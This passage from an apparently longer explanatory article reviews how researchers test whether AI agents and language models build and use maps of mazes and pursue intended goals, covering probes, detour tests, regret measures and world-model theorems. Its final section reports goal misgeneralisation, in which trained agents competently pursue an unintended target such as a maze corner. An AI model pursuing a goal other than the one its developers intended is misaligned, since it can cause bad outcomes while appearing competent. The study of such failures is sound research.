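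In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid (87% of the time on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest). This is probably because the probe read the map before the model began to reason, and the model could still consult the typed grid while reasoning. The decoded map may be a rough early version that the model later improves, or the probe may have decoded a better map inaccurately. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and goal made the decoded maps fit more moves, but it also made the test easier to pass.

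The researchers also looked for plans by training probes to predict the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the best probe for long sequences got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. After the model reasoned, probes were better at predicting the next move and worse at predicting moves further ahead. The model seems to have some information about its later route, but much less than the Sokoban agent does.

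In this study, probes could read a map from the model's activity, but interventions have not yet shown that the model uses it to choose moves. The researchers took two grids that required different moves and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer's activity never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions in the text where the probes could read the map. Copying the activity for the grid in every layer did change the move, but that is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid.

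Some of the model's errors also had a cause that would not appear in any map. In one set of grids, the researchers included a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. If so, an association stored in the weights was competing with the goal in the prompt.

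### Results stored for later use

So far, the main alternatives have been that an agent looks up a response stored during training or searches for a route when it has to choose. Fang and Rajan found that their small transformer did neither, whether in open grids or branching mazes.

If the transformer worked like a model-free learner, its activity should contain the value of each place. A probe could read values in the open grids, but it read them more accurately when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the number of moves, so it was probably picking up the geometry of the grid. In the branching mazes, the probe could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent across the whole maze.

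The agent did not work like a planner either, because in both the branching mazes and the open grids it could still choose correctly without its memories of the steps between its current location and the goal.

In the branching maze, the transformer instead marked the steps on the path from the root to the reward while it was still processing its memories, by combining neighbouring ones. The agent has to choose the correct branch at only six of the maze's 127 places, all of them on this path. Everywhere else, the best move is back towards the root or, at the goal, to stay put. When choosing a move, the transformer only had to check whether a memory of its current place was marked and, if so, take the branch stored in that memory.

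Fang and Rajan tested this by limiting which memories the last layer could use. Choices were as good as before when the layer could use only memories of the current location, but worse when it could use only memories that were not on the marked path. A single marked memory was useful in either direction because it also contained the move that reversed the step.

In the open grids, the stored result was the direction to the goal. Each memory came to include the position of its squares and the angle from there to the goal, as well as the original step. The memories come before the agent's current location in the transformer's input, so the transformer can compute these positions and angles before it processes the location from which the agent must choose.

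The transformer computed the marks from a maze it had just encountered, so they are not cached responses in the usual sense. It also doesn't search for a route when it has to move. The idea has precedents in Dyna, which also plans between decisions, and the successor representation, which stores forecasts for later use. But Dyna's designer chose its method, whereas the transformer acquired its own through meta-training. In a related approach, Bush's Sokoban agent carries its plan from one move to the next in its recurrent memory and revises it instead of starting again each time.

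An agent that stores results in this way can pass a latent-learning task easily, because it can mark the route as soon as it learns where the food is. Its performance on a detour depends on whether it updates the marks. In the five-place maze, it would mark the steps from S to A and from A to G. If the corridor from A to G then closed, an agent that updated its marks would turn towards B, while one that kept the old marks would go back to A, much like an agent with cached values. A researcher could distinguish the two by probing the marks after the agent met the barrier. If the old marks remained, erasing them should stop the agent from returning to A.

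In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) design transformers that track position separately from what they observe. This gives researchers a specific place to look for the map and alter it.

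## What does a pass or a failure prove, about maps and about goals?

Most evidence about artificial agents still comes from watching them in mazes, because few experimenters have the access or time to edit a network's plans as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. Behaviour alone can settle many questions, as long as an agent repeating a trained routine would fail the test.

### How to build the test

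To run such a test in the five-place maze, the experimenter trains an agent until it always goes from S through A to G and makes sure that it has also practised the longer way through B and C. The experimenter then freezes the weights, places the agent at A and lets it run into a new barrier in front of G. The agent goes back to S with its memory intact, and only its first turn there counts.

A copy of the agent serves as the control. It also visits A but finds the corridor open, and the experimenter returns it to S before it reaches G. If the copy also turns towards B, the agent may simply prefer the route it did not take last time. In a latent-learning test, the control is a matched agent that has explored a different maze.

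One correct turn could be luck. An animal can meet a given change for the first time only once, but an experimenter can restore a program to its earlier state and repeat the test as often as necessary. Repeating the same maze adds little, though, because an agent that always turns right after a dead end will pass every time if B is on the right. The experimenter therefore needs many layouts and the mirror image of each. Arghal and colleagues similarly reflected, rotated and transposed their language model's grids and swapped the start with the goal. They found no significant change in its performance, so it was probably not relying on a preference for one side.

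The results also need a baseline from an agent that moves at random. In the small mazes of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a trained agent reached a goal object in 4 steps on average, while a random agent took 96. But the random agent usually got there before time ran out, so counting only arrivals would have shown little difference between them.

Nothing visible from the junction should mark the goal, or the agent can pass the test by approaching what it sees. The experimenter should also check the training log and report how often the corridor blocked in the test had been closed during training, and how often any corridor had been. If the test corridor was sometimes closed, the agent may have memorized that detour. If only other corridors were closed, as in the training of Banino's agent, a pass is still informative, but less so than if no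 corridor had ever been closed.

### Seeing a change and using it

An agent that returns to the barrier may not have registered it, or may have registered it without changing its choice at S. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that helps to separate the two; LoCA stands for local change adaptation. The agent first trains on a grid with an exit at each end, where exit 1 earns 4 points and exit 2 earns 2, until its behaviour settles. Then exit 1 drops to 1 point. For a while the agent starts every run close to exit 1, behind a one-way passage, so it can experience only the change. Finally, it trains on the whole grid, and the researchers pause training at intervals to test it from a point about halfway between the exits.

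A planner can combine the new reward with its old map and go straight to exit 2. A learner that stored values along the way to exit 1 has had no chance to correct them. The score is

regret = sum over all tests of (1 − share of runs that end at exit 2) × training steps between tests

A score of 0 means that the agent chose correctly from the first test. For comparison, the researchers also trained each learner from scratch with the new rewards. The figures are in thousands of steps:

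| Learner | From scratch | After seeing the change near exit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7.3 | 0 |
| Planner with irrelevant information in its input | 33.0 | 0 |
| Model-based, but updates only its current place | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Q-learning (model-free) | 68.3 | 39.5 |

When learning from scratch, the handicapped planner and Sarsa look much the same, so you couldn't tell from their learning speed which one plans. But once both have seen the change, only the planner acts on it everywhere.

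Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the procedure in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They give only a yes-or-no verdict, and they give no verdict if the agent never mastered the original task. Requiring mastery would have excluded several of the language-model results, because the models could hardly retrace a route they had just seen.

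In Wan and colleagues' experiment, three learners with models did about equally well on the original task, but only one adapted when the task changed. That learner used its model to update the values of places chosen at random. The second updated only the value of the place where it stood, so it revised nothing elsewhere while it was confined near exit 1. The third had learned to predict two steps ahead, but its predictions held only if it kept to its old habits, a weakness shared by the successor representation.

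Average scores would have been misleading here, because Sarsa scored higher during the confined phase than the two model-based learners that failed. It kept going to exit 1 and collecting its single point, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Wan and colleagues also found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep agents that learn models, adapted poorly when they had to move a jointed arm to one of two targets. Both agents are old now, and *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a remedy that changes which past experience such agents discard. Still, the results show that an agent can have a model and fail to use it.

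In the five-place maze, the experimenter can measure both abilities by checking, after the agent has met the barrier, whether it still tries to enter G from A and whether it still turns towards A from S. An agent that avoids the corridor at A but keeps turning towards A from S has detected the change but doesn't use it when choosing its route from S.

### Five stages of difficulty

*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) is a good model for grading such tests. The agent, a recurrent network trained by a policy-gradient method, saw a maze in first person and had 1,200 steps per episode. Each time it reached the goal it earned 10 points, and the program put it back in the maze without moving the goal. The researchers then varied the starting point, the goal and the maze itself.

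They used two measures. The first compares the time the agent takes to find the goal with the time it takes to return:

Latency-1:>1 = (N − 1) × τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

N is the number of arrivals, τ₁ is the step of the first arrival and τ_N is the step of the last. Suppose an agent arrives at steps 300, 380, 500 and 600. It took 300 steps to find the goal and then an average of 100 steps to return to it. The formula gives 3 × 300 / 300 = 3.

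The other measure concerns the quality of the return trips:

distance inefficiency = distance travelled after the first arrival / sum of the shortest distances from each restart to the goal

If the shortest distances for the three return trips were 10, 15 and 15 metres and the agent walked a total of 60 metres, its inefficiency is 60 / 40 = 1.5. So this agent returns to the goal three times as fast as it first found it, but still walks 50% farther than it needs to.

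| Stage | Goal | Start | Maze | Latency-1:>1 | Distance inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Always the same | About 1 | About 1 |
| 2 | Fixed | Random | Always the same | About 1 | About 1 |
| 3 | New each episode | Fixed | Always the same | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 4 | New each episode | Random | Always the same | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 5 | New each episode | Random | One of 1,000 | About 1 | Large |

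A latency ratio of 1 has opposite meanings at the two ends of the table. With a fixed goal, the agent has already learned where to go, so its first trip is as fast as later ones. In stage 5, it searches on the first trip and apparently keeps searching on later ones, so they are no faster.

An agent can pass much of this series with cached responses. A stored chain of turns is enough for stage 1, and one stored turn per place is enough for stage 2. In stages 3 and 4 the agent has to remember where it found the goal, but its weights can still hold a practised route to every possible goal position. Only in stage 5 does the agent have to learn a layout within the episode, because it has never seen the mazes before.

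When Dhiman and colleagues tested the agent on 100 unseen mazes, they no longer found any measurable sign that it used what it had discovered. It did no better on ten of the mazes it had trained on, so the problem was not only that the mazes were new. Training on 100 mazes instead of 10 raised its average reward, but training on 1,000 did not raise it further. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned a general way of exploring, which 100 mazes were enough to teach.

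They also tested the agent in two very simple mazes, each with two routes to the goal. In one, it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time and mostly set off in the direction it was facing. In the other, where its initial heading favoured neither route, it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time, with a great deal of variation.

Dhiman and colleagues treat any latency ratio above 1 as better than random exploration, but this threshold is too low when they average the ratio over episodes. For example, an agent with no memory might take either 100 or 300 steps to find the goal each time, with equal probability. Over two arrivals, its four equally likely ratios are 1, 3, 1/3 and 1, which average 1.33. The results for stages 3 and 4 are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of map use than they look, and the result for stage 5 is stronger evidence against it. Scoring a random agent with the same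 formula would give the baseline that an agent has to beat.

None of the five stages changes a maze the agent has already learned, so the series tests learning and memory but not replanning. A sixth stage could close a corridor after the agent first arrives.

### What a failure can mean

The agent may have made no map, which is the most obvious explanation of the stage 5 result, but it may also have explored too little to make one, forgotten what it found, or had no reason to use it.

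Memory partly explains the results of some later agents. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) trains agents on recordings from 100 mazes and tests them in 20 new ones, with 30 attempts at each. Only the agent that could retrieve past experience from an external memory improved over the attempts. Its average reward was still lower in the new mazes, at about 0.4, than in the training mazes, at 0.65.

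A simple way to check whether an agent uses what it remembers from earlier attempts is to clear its memory between them. If its performance doesn't drop, it wasn't using those memories. In the experiments in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, the program instead returns the agent to the start without clearing its recurrent memory. Agents then shortened their paths from one attempt to the next, which random networks rarely did.

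Poor exploration can look like poor memory. An agent that never entered the corridor to B cannot plan a detour through it, however good its map of everything else. In *METTA* (2026), two earlier kinds of agent often retraced paths they had explored, even after finding the goal. The new agent learned to search more of the maze in its first episode, then headed for the goal more directly in later ones. Its better results could come from exploring more as well as from remembering better. Giving agents a ready-made record of exploration, as Zhang and colleagues did with language models, would separate the two.

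The choice of which runs to score also matters. Fang and Rajan left out environments in which their agent never came across the reward, which makes sense for measuring how well an agent uses what it knows. But if 60 out of 100 agents find the food and 54 of those later return directly, the success rate is 90% for using knowledge (54 of 60) and 54% for the whole task (54 of 100), and readers need both figures.

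An agent may also know the way to the goal but not go there because another reward is worth more to it. Dhiman's mazes contained apples worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 10-point goal 60 steps away has a present value of only 0.46, while an apple 5 steps away has a present value of 0.77, so even an agent with a perfect map would go for the apple. This probably doesn't explain Dhiman's result, because removing the apples made no noticeable difference. An experimenter can check for this problem by giving a planner the true map and the same rewards and discount factor. If the planner also ignores the goal, the agent's failure to approach it isn't evidence about its map.

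Psychologists have met this problem in rats. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) recall in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that Dickinson and Dawson found thirst changed how hard rats worked for sugar water only if the rats had previously tasted the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the rats gave no sign that thirst had changed what they wanted, and an experimenter could easily have concluded that they were acting from habit.

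### Belief and desire

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for when it is justified to explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, restates them. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its action relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome.

An animal may approach food because it wants it, without knowing what approaching does, as an experiment by Hershberger shows. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes the set-up as a looking-glass world. When hungry chicks ran towards a food bowl, it moved away at twice their speed, and when they ran away, it came towards them at twice their speed. They could reach the food only by retreating from it. A chick that keeps running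 at the bowl evidently wants the food, but its running does not reflect knowledge of what running does.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that such an animal may still believe that approaching works, because it sometimes gets the food anyway. Heyes and Dickinson replied with one pigeon's record. A light had always signalled food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out, so food followed the light again, and the pecking came back. This happened twice in 40 trials. The pigeon started pecking again after getting food for holding back, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that pecking brings food.

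Experimenters could build a looking-glass maze for artificial agents, in which the goal recedes when the agent approaches and comes closer when the agent backs away. An agent that just heads for the goal would fail while its weights stayed fixed. A pass would prove less than a failure, because a Q-learner that kept updating could learn to back away without representing why that works.

Heyes and Dickinson also argue that a cognitive map is not enough to meet their criteria. A map might influence behaviour in ways unrelated to what it represents, so the evidence has to come from actions that make sense given the map's content. Researchers can get this evidence by editing a map inside a network and watching where the agent goes, but not by reading the map with a probe.

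Maze tasks mainly test belief. In a detour task, a turn that used to lead to the food no longer does, and the experimenter checks whether the agent's choice changes. The food is as desirable as before, so the task can't show whether the agent's choice depends on wanting it. The standard test of desire is outcome devaluation. In *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) let 24 rats eat their fill of the reward beforehand, and the number that went to the reward's usual place fell from 14 to 6.

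Latent learning comes closer to testing desire, since the outcome becomes valuable only after the animal has explored. But with artificial agents, the experimenter usually gives the goal as an instruction in the input. If the agent goes somewhere else when that instruction changes, the instruction controls its route. This doesn't show whether the agent has any goal of its own when the instruction is missing or ambiguous.

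### What an agent must know to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. This model is an estimate of the probability that a given action will lead from one state to another.

The idea of the proof fits into the five-place maze, if the agent can leave G again and carry on. Someone who has never seen the maze wants to know whether the corridor from A to G is open, and can only give the agent tasks and watch its first move. They offer it a choice of two:

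- First turn towards B. Later, try the corridor from A and arrive at G.
- First turn towards A. Later, try the corridor from A and fail to arrive at G.

A competent agent turns towards B if the corridor is open, because only the task that starts towards B is then possible, and towards A if it is closed. The questioner can therefore tell from the agent's first turn whether the corridor is open, and can draw the whole graph map by asking about every action in every place.

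The same method works when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a door in the corridor opens seven times in ten. The questioner asks the agent to try it ten times and offers a choice between getting through at most k times and more than k times. For k = 6, "more than six" succeeds with probability 0.65, so the agent should choose that. For k = 7, "at most seven" succeeds with probability 0.62, so the agent should choose that instead. The agent switches at k = 7 out of ten tries, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the door opens.

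Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. The agent must achieve each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals that the agent may have to achieve one after another. If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the unreliable door, if an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. If the failure rate is 0.5 and the depth is 5, the bound is 0.46, which is nearly useless. When every corridor is either always open or always closed, as in the example with two tasks, P is 1 or 0 and the bound is zero.

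The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from each state to every other, and that the effects of actions do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent observes the state completely, does not choose at random, and is competent at goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a model.

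In an experiment, agents learned from random walks through an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. A version of the questioning method still recovered fairly accurate models, which improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also proves that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent must master far fewer goals.

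Cifuentes acknowledges that, in the extension to partial observation, an agent could meet the requirements even if every state looked the same to it. It would need to know the probabilities to make the right first move, but it could then wander at random until it succeeded, perhaps without knowing that it had. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false. The extended theorem is therefore little help in deciding whether a robot with a camera steers by a map when it has to reach a room quickly.

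An ordinary pass in a maze doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions either. "Reach G" is a goal of depth 1, for which the bound is trivial. Even if an agent were excellent at reaching any named place, the theorem would guarantee nothing about its model.

The larger difficulty is that an agent may contain a model without using it to plan. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices encode a model. An enormous table could list the right move for every goal and every place. The questioner could recover a perfect map from it, but an agent that used the table would only be looking up cached responses. If someone closed the corridor from A to G, the table would still list the old moves. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the effects of actions never change. It is good evidence that broad competence requires knowledge of the surroundings, but a detour task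 is still needed to find out whether the agent can revise its choices when that knowledge changes.

Richens and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment.

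### Going to the wrong place

The theorem also assumes that the questioner knows which goal the agent is pursuing. Richens and colleagues point out that a goal and a model together determine what an agent should do, and that someone who knows the agent's behaviour and either the goal or the model can try to work out the other. Someone watching an agent in a maze often knows neither the goal nor the model for certain.

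Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clear case of an agent whose apparent goal was not the intended one. They trained a network to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

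A fixed sequence of turns would not have taken the agent there, because the mazes varied. It had learned to navigate mazes, but towards the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent in new circumstances does nothing sensible. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can cause very bad outcomes.

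To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following some fixed rule:

p(path | agent) = sum over goals of p(path | goal) × prior probability of the goal

p(path | device) = sum over rules of p(path | rule) × prior probability of the rule

In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading competently to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. The method is hard to use in larger settings because someone has to list the possible goals and rules and decide how likely each one is.

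A network's behavior can also be more complicated than always heading for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 area at the upper right. The network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, so a handful of test mazes could have suggested either goal.

Varying the training levels helps an agent learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger area, the agent got better at finding it elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the cheese maze with a method that concentrates training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was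 normally at the right-hand end, placing it at random in only 2% of training levels helped a great deal. An experimenter testing for the right goal should therefore search the training log for even rare levels where the goal object was not in its usual place.

They also need a suitable baseline, because a competent agent covers a lot of ground and will sometimes touch the target by accident. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin must have had some influence on them.

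The corner-seeking agent could probably pass a detour task in which the cheese stayed in its usual corner, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it wanted the cheese. To distinguish the two goals, the experimenter has to move the cheese as well as block the route. The five-place maze with the side room, D, off B allows both. Suppose the food has always been in G. The experimenter closes the corridor from A to G, puts the food in D and lets the agent learn of both changes. An agent looking for food and one heading for G will both turn towards B, which is a sensible choice for either goal. At B, the agent looking for food will enter D, while the other will continue through C to G, which is now empty.
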